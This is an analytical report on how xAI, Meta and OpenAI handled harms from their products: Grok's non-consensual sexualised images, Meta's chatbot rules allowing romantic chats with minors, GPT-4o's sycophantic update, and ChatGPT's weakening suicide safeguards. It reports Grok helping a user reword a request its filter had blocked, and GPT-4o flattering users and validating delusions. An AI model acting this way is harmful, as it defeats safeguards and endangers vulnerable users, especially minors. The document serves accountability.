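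X and xAI left Reuters' detailed questions unanswered, and xAI repeatedly sent a stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies."

In *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*, Peters also found that it was still easy to get sexualised edits of real people after the announcement. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it appeared to involve minors, which the group reported to the French authorities. The group's brief does not explain how the group selected the conversations, so the result can't be generalised to all use of Grok.

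Shortly before Virginia sued in November 2026, state investigators using a test account found that Grok still turned ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images without asking about consent. When a filter blocked a request, Grok helped the investigator reword it. If this is right, users no longer needed any skill to get past the filter, but the evidence comes from a litigant and no court has yet tested it.

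### Musk's and X's defence

In January Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok. He said Grok did not normally make illegal images, and that when "adversarial hacking" of prompts produced something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately".

The denial concerns only nakedness, and most of the 30 images that Bouchaud found by hand showed bikinis or transparent clothes, so it could be literally true despite most of that evidence. However, Bouchaud also recorded Grok complying with a request for an overtly sexual picture of a teenager. The claim about hacking is weaker still, because AI Forensics found that simple requests had been enough. Indicator cited a CNN report that the wave of abuse followed a meeting at which Musk had complained about restrictions on Grok's image generation. If that is correct, "bug" is a poor description of what went wrong.

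Musk also accused British critics of looking for an excuse for censorship. When it opened its investigation, Ofcom (2026) stated that it "is not a censor", since it does not tell platforms which posts to remove, and that British law does not require them to restrict what people elsewhere see. It judges whether a platform has taken appropriate steps against content that is already illegal. This answers much of the charge. The strongest penalty is still a concern, because in serious cases a court could order internet providers to block a site, which would also cut British users off from lawful posts. Ofcom itself described that as a significant intervention. People also disagree about where the law's limits lie. A bikini picture made without consent can humiliate someone and still fall outside laws written for nudity, and Indicator doubted that people could use the American law on intimate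 images to have such pictures removed.

By November the company had shifted its emphasis to blaming users who attacked its safeguards. Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* reported a statement from X's safety account that people who made explicit deepfakes had "deliberately" broken its terms, and that it would keep adjusting its protections as they changed tactics. SpaceX has sued at least two people in the United States for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Suing abusers may deter some of them, but blaming users does not explain why Grok produced images for Reuters reporters who had said plainly that the person did not consent.

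### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom's investigation is still open eleven months after it began. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. During the investigation, Ofcom had discovered that accounts without a completed age check could, in certain conditions, see pornography on X. X fixed this fault, which was not directly connected to Grok, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children without making a finding. In October Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice telling X what it believes the company did wrong. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

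Under the Online Safety Act, the investigation still cannot cover the standalone Grok service, but SpaceXAI restricted the service after discussions with Ofcom. Ofcom reported that the January limits on images of real people resulted from those discussions. Later limits stop people with British internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornographic images through the app or links, and stop companion chatbots such as "Ani" from holding sexually explicit conversations with British users. Ofcom promised to monitor these limits but published no test of how well they work. The lack of a test matters because Reuters, whose team included reporters in Britain, was still obtaining sexualised images at the end of January.

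The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve documents about Grok and opened its own investigation on 26 January. It had reached no decision by 3 December, according to Vergnolle, who also found that X's yearly risk reports had never mentioned Grok. Meanwhile, the EU changed its law, which since 2 December has banned AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban is a direct response to the Grok scandal, but the term "sexually explicit" may not cover many of the bikini pictures that started it.

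California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent a letter ordering X and xAI to stop generating explicit images without consent. Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue, on 23 November, under consumer-protection law. According to HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Virginia argues that X's January statements were false, deceptive or misleading because people could still make the images in the app and on the website. A court may therefore have to decide whether a company can mislead the public with a promise that is accurate about only one of its services.

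### The five questions

The paywall raises revenue instead of costing X money, so even a careless company would happily introduce it. Outsiders therefore can't use it to judge how seriously X took the harm. It did reduce the number of images, but as a response to abuse it comes close to pure damage control.

The account ban is harder to classify. It specified the account, the clothing and the users it covered, and outsiders could check it by looking at the account's posts. X probably lost some of the traffic that Bier had celebrated, although X's revenue is a small part of SpaceX's. The ban also spared people the serious harm of having altered photographs of themselves appear under their own posts. The country blocks were much vaguer, because without a list of countries nobody could tell whether a particular image should have been impossible to make.

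The standalone service is much harder to check because testers can try requests but cannot see what other people make. On X's own platform, the company has also blocked research into such images by the organisation AlgorithmWatch, Marsh reported in *Sexualized images on X*.

None of the January restrictions came with a penalty for failure, but X still benefited quickly from announcing them. Ofcom called the announcement a "welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. Reuters' later tests did the company little harm at the time. Before it sued, Virginia offered the companies the chance to make a firmer promise by signing a formal assurance to the state that they would comply with the law, and they declined. A company might refuse for ordinary legal reasons, such as not wanting to appear to admit fault, but the refusal meant there was still no penalty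 for breaking their promises.

The British limits are recent and depend heavily on SpaceXAI's cooperation. If the company let Ani resume explicit conversations with British users, Ofcom might have to establish that the Act covered the service before it could intervene.

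## Chatbots and minors at Meta and OpenAI

Conversations between teenagers and chatbots are private, unlike the pictures that Grok's account posted publicly, which anyone could count. Outsiders have to piece together what happens in these conversations from internal documents, test accounts, chat logs that families release after a death, and the figures companies choose to publish. At Meta, such evidence revealed written rules that allowed bots to flirt with children. At OpenAI, the problems were a model that agreed with users too readily and safeguards that could weaken as a conversation went on.

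### What Meta's rules allowed

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters text. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

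Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it that month, the company removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said those policies prohibit content that sexualises children. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to release the updated document.

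The approval is the main reason to doubt the word "error". A reviewer can overlook a stray sentence in 200 pages, but this document sorted examples into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A bot could praise an eight-year-old's body in affectionate terms but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Somebody must have thought about romantic talk with children to draw that line. And since staff used the document to build and train the bots, a bot that flirted with a child was working as specified. In a letter to Zuckerberg, the American senator Edward Markey (2025) wrote that Meta's rules repeatedly used children in their examples even though the company claims to keep children off its platforms, and he asked how staff proposed and approved such examples.

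Stone's reply is defensible if a higher policy at Meta did forbid these conversations and the working document contradicted it. That would be decoupling, with a strict policy for the public and a laxer one for the people training the bots. It would also be a failure of review, which is more serious than a drafting mistake, even if nobody wanted the result. An advocate quoted by Common Dreams went further and called the rules "a system designed to normalize inappropriate interactions with minors". The approval is evidence that the permission was not an oversight, but it doesn't show that Meta aimed to normalise such conversations.

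According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, The Wall Street Journal had already reported in April 2025 that Meta's bots had held explicitly sexual conversations with users who said they were minors. The rules stayed in place for another four months.

### What Meta changed

Meta called its first changes "temporary". It said it would train its bots not to flirt with minors and to refer them to experts instead of discussing self-harm. It also said it would keep minors away from custom bots that users had designed for sexual role-play.

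On 17 October, Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced parental controls on behalf of Instagram and Meta's AI division in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*. Parents would be able to switch off one-on-one chats with AI characters (bots with an invented personality), block particular characters, and see which topics their children discussed. They could not switch off Meta's general assistant (Fortune, 2025), although the Content Risk Standards had governed both the assistant and the characters.

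Mosseri and Wang also described the replies that teenagers would get as "inspired by" film ratings for ages 13 and over. In April 2026, Meta reached an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, which runs the American film rating system. Meta then added that the association had not worked on its settings or endorsed them, and that the experience might not match the ratings. Parents who had taken the rating as a fixed standard must therefore rely on Meta's own judgement of what it permits.

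Meta's strongest measure was its announcement on 23 January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide within weeks. The suspension covered users who had given a teenager's birthday or whom Meta's software suspected of being teenagers. Meta was building new characters, and a spokesperson said it was suspending access because it did not want to build the parental controls twice, according to Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*. Whatever the motive, the suspension completely removes the hazard the characters pose to teenagers whom Meta identifies correctly, but only until the new characters are ready.

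The tools for parents arrived in stages:

| When | What Meta introduced | What parents learn |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Summaries of the past seven days' conversations with Meta AI | Categories such as schoolwork or wellbeing, without the chats |
| July 2026 | Alerts about teenagers' AI chats | That a chat suggests a risk of suicide |
| October 2026 | Supervision in the separate Meta AI app | Topics, again without the conversations |

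Bizcommunity's *Meta expands parental controls with teen AI visibility, joining rivals* described the summaries, and ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) described the alerts. Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) covered the last step, which applied globally, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026). Withholding the conversations from parents protects a teenager's privacy, which matters especially to one who fears a parent. But a summary that lists "wellbeing" may refer to a question about sleep or to something much graver, so the later alerts filled a gap. None of these tools lets a parent check whether the bot's replies were appropriate.

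### What the court documents added

Three days after Meta announced the suspension, internal emails and messages became public in New Mexico's lawsuit over Facebook and Instagram. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) carried Reuters' account of them. They date from early 2024, when Meta launched its companion bots, and are directly relevant to the claim of error.

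In January 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote that he could not defend a product that let adults create romantic characters under 18. The company's global safety head agreed. In March one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls", but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Colleagues were at the time working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, asked in an email whether the company wanted its companions to be known for sexual conversations with teenagers.

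Stone accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking", and the evidence of Zuckerberg's own views is mixed. Zuckerberg wrote none of the cited documents. In one, an employee relayed his view that Meta should block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romantic chats with under-18 characters. According to a meeting summary from the same month, he asked for rules "less restrictive than proposed". New Mexico chose the documents for its lawsuit, and other messages might be less damaging.

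The evidence on parental controls is harder to explain away. If the employee's account is right, Meta rejected in March 2024 the kind of control it announced in October 2025. It had the idea and staff who wanted to build it, so the 19-month delay was a choice. The messages also show that people at Meta were arguing about romance bots and minors well before Reuters obtained the rules, which makes it harder to believe that the company overlooked the issue.

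### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI's first episode arose from a model update, not from a rule that permitted harm. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive acts. Many users complained, and some posted ChatGPT replies that supported delusions, VentureBeat (2025) reported. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI edited the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

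The problem came from how OpenAI trains its models. During reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how a change of weights can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the totals are

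honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72
flattering: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

and training favours honesty. With equal weights the honest reply earns 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70. The preference flips once the main signal's share falls below 62.5%, although nobody has decided to reward flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for a related reason. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect when a model flatters them. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

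OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has an entire section on it. Yet OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. This is a clear case of decoupling, and outsiders could recognise it because OpenAI had published the rule.

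The developer Simon Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin, but he compared the longer one, published on 2 May, to a good engineering report after a service failure. In the longer explanation, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good. The second promise addresses the actual mistake, but OpenAI still decides how much unease among its testers is enough to block a launch.

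### The Raine lawsuit and the safeguards that followed

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and Altman. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that the product was defective, that it gave him encouragement and harmful information, and that OpenAI put profit ahead of children's safety. The flattering update can't explain his conversations with ChatGPT, because they all took place before it.

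On 26 August 2025, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, citing "recent heartbreaking cases". The company admitted that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. A model might point to a crisis line at the first mention of suicide and, many messages later, give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent. People who use a chatbot for hours are most exposed to this fault.

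A week later OpenAI set out a plan for the next 120 days. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), it had begun to route conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI said these models apply safety rules more consistently. Parents would be able to link their accounts to a teenager's, adjust how the model behaved, and be notified if the system detected acute distress. By the spring of 2026 the controls also included quiet hours and limits on voice and image features, Bizcommunity reported. Like Meta, OpenAI generally does not show parents full conversations.

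OpenAI took a different tone in court, where it argued in November 2025 that the harm resulted from Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and noted that its terms prohibit users from seeking advice about self-harm. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, also reported its argument that the complaint quoted the chat logs selectively, and that Adam had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used the tool. Those points bear on causation, and a court will need the full logs, which are under seal, to weigh them. The terms of service are a much weaker defence of ChatGPT's safety, because OpenAI expects some users to express suicidal thoughts and so trains ChatGPT to respond to them. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

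### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a figure of 500 million weekly users that spring, and 0.15% of that is 750,000 people a week. Few outsiders could have produced these percentages. They cover all ages and don't show how many of the users were minors, or whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse.

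OpenAI also estimated that its update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% compared with an August version. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader rated 91% of the new model's replies acceptable, up from 77% before the update. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared the new model with GPT-4o on such conversations found 52% fewer undesirable answers. Clinicians agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases, which limits the precision of any such score.

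OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so the 9% doesn't describe ordinary use. It also defined what counted as a good reply and selected which results to publish. A percentage improvement means little without a baseline. In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced poor replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. In October, it rated only 27% of the earlier GPT-5's replies acceptable on a new, deliberately hard test of mental health conversations. Both statements can be true, but a parent who read only the August one would have had too favorable an impression of GPT-5.

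A further update addressed danger that builds up over separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), dated 14 May, introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. In OpenAI's tests, safe replies in cases of suicide and self-harm improved by 39% across several conversations and by 50% in long single conversations. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

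### Why alerts and age prediction are hard

Both companies now promise to detect when a teenager is in danger and tell a parent. This is difficult because such cases are rare, and OpenAI acknowledges the problem by comparing its detection to screening for a rare disease. Suppose 0.15% of a million users, or 1,500 people, are at risk. A hypothetical detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 1,350 people at risk and raise 9,985 false alarms. About 12% of its alerts would be correct. A stricter detector would needlessly frighten fewer families but miss more teenagers who need help.

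Protections for minors also depend on age assurance, meaning methods of estimating or verifying a user's age, because without it a teenager who claims to be an adult escapes all of them. Meta says it uses AI to place suspected teenagers under those protections even if they give an adult's age. OpenAI was strengthening its age detection when it released the October figures, according to Tech Digest. Mistakes can leave children with the adult version, restrict adults, or push adults to prove their age.

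One lawsuit concerns a death that occurred after OpenAI announced its 2025 safeguards. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His parents allege that he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days earlier and that nobody alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They also allege that ChatGPT had information showing he was 15. No court has yet tested these claims. His father said the family had never worried about the technology, and OpenAI has no obvious way to reach parents who have not linked their accounts. In August 2025, OpenAI also said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, describes months of conversations in which ChatGPT gradually led him to believe that life was suffering.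 Three weeks after his death, OpenAI announced the safety summaries, which are meant for risks that emerge slowly.

### The lawsuits in late 2026

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) explains that much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, but people suing over a service generally have to prove carelessness. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service. Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026) reports that the company made a similar argument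 in Florida over a mass shooting.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on 14 October eight more attorneys general filed suits, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. The attorneys general say that some guardrails are easy to get around, that the company used children's data without proper consent, and that it did too little to establish whether users were children. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they amount to one argument rather than eight separate findings.

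### How the two responses compare

| | Meta's chatbot rules | GPT-4o's flattery | ChatGPT and users in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the fault | Staff raised concerns in 2024; reporters exposed the rules in 2025 | Testers had doubts before release; users complained afterwards | Families, from chat logs; OpenAI said it had also learned of the weakness over time |
| Speed | Removed passages within two weeks of Reuters' questions, 17 months after staff had pressed for parental controls | Began the withdrawal three days after full release | Published a plan within weeks of the first lawsuit and an improved model by October |
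| Published cause | "Error", without an account of the approval in its reply to Reuters | A detailed technical explanation | Safeguards can weaken in long chats |
| Measurement | No failure rates in the announcement of October 2025 | New tests promised | Before-and-after figures from its own tests |

OpenAI did better than Meta on explanation and measurement, and its 120-day plan gave outsiders a date by which to judge it. Meta's October announcement was fairly specific about what parents could switch off, but it promised the controls only from "early next year". Meta gave up more in one respect, because suspending the characters lost it the attention of teenagers around the world, which is worth money to a company that sells advertising. OpenAI withdrew a model that users in its trials had liked, but by then public complaints had also made the model harder to keep.

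Outsiders cannot easily check either company's fixes. A tester with a teenager's account can immediately see whether Meta's characters are available, but must hold many long conversations to learn whether a safeguard fails late in one. Because Meta refused to release its revised rules, outsiders cannot compare its bots' replies with them. Adler could make that comparison for ChatGPT because OpenAI had published its Model Spec.

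Several measures could also be short-lived. Meta called both its retraining and its suspension temporary. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, but Thubron reported that it relaxed restrictions on mental health topics a month later.

The announcements set no penalty for breaking their commitments, so enforcement depends largely on the courts. If courts treat ChatGPT as a product, OpenAI can expect to lose more money from a weak safeguard, and repairs that now depend on its goodwill would save it at least as much as they cost. The states' suits would penalize OpenAI for reassuring statements it cannot support. That could make its claims more accurate, or discourage it from publishing figures as candid as those of October 2025. The Habib family wants children's access to ChatGPT restricted until an independent party verifies that it is safe, a remedy that would not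 rely on OpenAI's own account.

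## Meta's teen safety tools and the 2026 court judgment

Meta was in dispute over what it knew about Instagram's effect on teenagers years before its chatbot rules became public. In 2023, 29 states jointly sued the company in federal court. They alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use, collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, and misled the public about the risks. The Wisconsin Department of Justice said Meta was "internally documenting" harm to children's mental health while failing to warn parents. Meta denies the allegations. The case ended in August 2026 with a consent judgment that made some of Meta's voluntary tools compulsory and added stricter ones.

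### What Meta's research measured

*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces the states' investigation to articles that The Wall Street Journal began publishing in 2021. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had given the newspaper a large collection of internal documents. In one of them, a 2020 presentation, Meta's researchers reported that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. On an earlier slide, this kind of answer became the causal claim that Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls.

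The survey could not support the slide because it asked girls who already felt bad about their bodies what they thought Instagram did to them, and it had no comparison group of similar girls who stayed off the app. Meta raised similar objections in 2021. It added that on eleven of the twelve problems surveyed, all except body image, more of the girls affected thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. Meta was right about the slide, but a benefit to most girls does not cancel harm to a vulnerable minority. Parents could not have known about either result until the documents leaked.

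A 2021 survey of Instagram users is more relevant to the charge of deception. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to Meta as a consultant, helped design it. About one in eight respondents aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance in the previous seven days. At the trial in August 2026, Béjar testified that Meta's internal studies found much higher rates of harmful experiences than the company acknowledged publicly, according to WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

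Meta's public reports mostly gave prevalence, the share of all views that are of rule-breaking content. The company's reply is that prevalence and surveys measure different things. This is true, and the two can be very far apart. Suppose that 0.05% of views are of harmful posts, that these are spread at random, and that a teenager sees 1,000 posts a week. The chance of seeing at least one harmful post that week is

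1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 39%

Meta's published figure of 0.05% could be accurate even though two in five teenagers accurately reported seeing something harmful. A count of posts also leaves out private messages, which strangers can use to approach a child. Even an accurate figure could mislead parents, because they would want to know how likely their child was to have a bad experience.

Court filings made public in November 2025 described a third study, from 2020, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, and its spokesman, Stone, said the method was flawed. A study in which people change their behaviour can give better evidence of cause than a survey, but these people knew they had stopped and may have felt better because they expected to. The study was also not specific to teenagers.

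The states also argued that Meta had understated how long people spend on its apps, and in February 2026 a judge ordered the company to supply updated data (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL*). In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the case, finding that the deception claims depended on disputed facts. She also ruled that Meta had not met the notice and consent requirements of the federal children's privacy law, if that law applied, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. The parties settled in the second week of the trial, so the jury never decided whether Meta had deceived anyone.

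### Teen Accounts and the tests of 2025

Meta's early tools were mostly suggestions. "Take a Break" encouraged teenagers to close Instagram. The states told the court that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had promoted it in public although very few teenagers used it. In January 2024 Meta added a "nighttime nudge". Fortune (2024) described it as a black screen with a message suggesting a break, which appeared after 10 p.m. once a teenager had spent more than ten minutes on the app. Teenagers could ignore the reminder but not turn it off.

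Teen Accounts, launched in September 2024, changed the default settings instead. Instagram made teenagers' accounts private, restricted who could message them, and muted notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. Users under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Because most people keep default settings, this was a more serious measure than a tool that teenagers had to find and switch on.

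A year later, Béjar tested Instagram's safety tools with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group based at New York University and Northeastern University, and several child-safety organisations. They used test accounts, and their report, *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, rated 47 tools:

| Rating | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red: ineffective or no longer available | 30 | 64% |
| Yellow: reduced harm, with limitations | 9 | 19% |
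| Green: worked as described | 8 | 17% |

Meta objected that the report misrepresented how the tools work and how families use them. It said teenagers in Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Both sides could be right, because the testers looked for ways past each tool while Meta described the average teenager. A filter can reduce unwanted messages overall yet fail to stop a determined adult. The totals also give every tool equal weight, so a minor feature that Meta had retired counts as much as a broken message filter. Béjar later testified for the states, but his part in the tests is less of a concern than it would be for an unpublished study because anyone with test accounts can repeat them.

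### The verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico's separate lawsuit, a jury found that Meta had put profit ahead of children's safety and imposed a $375 million penalty, according to Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. A New Mexico judge later ruled the company a public nuisance and ordered it to pay nearly $1 billion, News Anyway reported. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

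The Los Angeles award was tiny for Meta, but about 9,800 similar injury cases are pending against the largest social media companies. At $6 million each, they would cost the defendants about $59 billion. This figure is only an illustration, since plaintiffs can lose and many will settle for less. Meta has since agreed to pay two teenagers a reported total of $7 million. The verdicts showed that juries could find against the company, and the states' trial began five months later.

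### What the judgment requires

The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presenting the states' case. On 26 August the parties filed a settlement between Meta and 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Gonzalez Rogers questioned the lawyers and approved it the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. PPC Land (2026) reported that the settlement took effect on 27 August.

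The table combines the terms in The Korea Times' *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* with those in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). The terms apply to users under 18 in the participating states and territories.

| Subject | Requirement | Exceptions and details |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | A parent can lift it; messages and long-form video do not count |
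| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | A parent can lift it; messaging stays available |
| Notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days | Direct messages and security alerts still arrive during school hours |
| Likes | Counts hidden by default | A supervising parent can restore them |
| Feed | Option of a feed without personalised recommendations | The teenager or a parent has to choose it |
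| Age assurance | At most 3% of users aged 13 to 15, and 10% of those aged 16 or 17, mistaken for adults | Meta treats new accounts as teenagers' accounts if it has not verified the user's age after 14 days |
| Reports from teenagers | Answer 90% within six hours | Covers reports in English or Spanish |
| Public statements | No false or misleading claims about safety features | Applies to future statements |

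The rules have important exceptions. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) calls the rule on likes a "ban", but the American think tank AEI noted that a parent can lift it. A teenager who has used up the two hours can still send messages or watch long videos.

The limits on age errors are unusually precise but still allow many mistakes. If Meta had 3 million users aged 13 to 15 and 2 million aged 16 or 17, it could treat 90,000 of the first group and 200,000 of the second as adults without breaching the judgment. To stay within the limits, its systems would also have to classify doubtful cases as teenagers, so more adults would have to prove their age. Measuring the error rates requires testing the system on people whose real ages are known.

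The six-hour rule is easy to check but covers only speed. Meta could meet it by quickly rejecting reports that deserved action. Meyer and Rowan saw this weakness in organisations that measure their activity rather than their results. The judgment partly guards against it by having an independent auditor assess whether Meta has introduced the safety features and whether they work.

### Five years or ten

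Most of the terms last ten years, but the daily limit and the night block, which would do most to reduce teenagers' time on the apps, last only five unless Meta's rivals adopt similar rules. If the rivals do, both terms will last ten years and become stricter. The daily limit will fall to one hour per app, with a maximum of two hours across all of them, and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

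Published accounts differ on how long the auditor will serve. The Korea Times reported ten years, while Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens?* cited experts at Johns Hopkins University who described a five-year review. Most of Meta's duties run for ten years, so if the auditor leaves after five, outsiders will find it much harder to detect breaches after that.

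The participating governments can ask a court to enforce the judgment, but JURIST noted that it gives private individuals no right to sue over a breach. A parent whose child gets past the night block must persuade an attorney general to act. Families, schools and school districts keep the separate claims they already had against Meta.

### The money

News reports gave the settlement's value as $16.7 billion, $17.1 billion or $18 billion because they counted different parts of it:

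| Part of the settlement | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed payments over ten years | $11.7 billion | $11.7 billion |
| Payments that depend on rivals | $5 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Older claims over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook users' data | $459 million | $17.16 billion |
| States' legal costs | $75 million | $17.23 billion |
| Separate settlement with Texas | More than $1 billion | Roughly $18 billion |

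Meta uses the $18 billion figure and divides it into $12.7 billion that is guaranteed and $5.3 billion that depends on rivals. Adding the Cambridge Analytica payment and the legal costs to Meta's figure gives a total close to the higher maximum of $18.59 billion.

The guaranteed $11.7 billion comes to $1.17 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Meta takes in a year's payment in less than two days. Even the full $18 billion would average 0.9% of 2025 revenue a year. The headline of a law scholar's analysis in Fortune (2026) similarly called the deal a 1% tax. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR the sum was "hardly a body blow". Florida refused to join the settlement, and its attorney general called the payments "peanuts".

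Before the settlement, Meta told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Ortutay and Chan reported that legal experts doubted this figure. Meta's revenue is a more useful comparison for the settlement. The $1.4 trillion figure makes the settlement look trivial, and a defendant may have its own reasons for stating the largest possible exposure. The comparison with revenue suggests that the money alone would not persuade Meta to change its apps. The limits on teenagers' time could matter more, because Meta sells advertising.

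### The payments that depend on rivals

Meta says the states will receive the last 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok each introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age assurance, and make a matching payment. Half of that share depends on YouTube and half on TikTok. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) lists Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as a third company that must agree.

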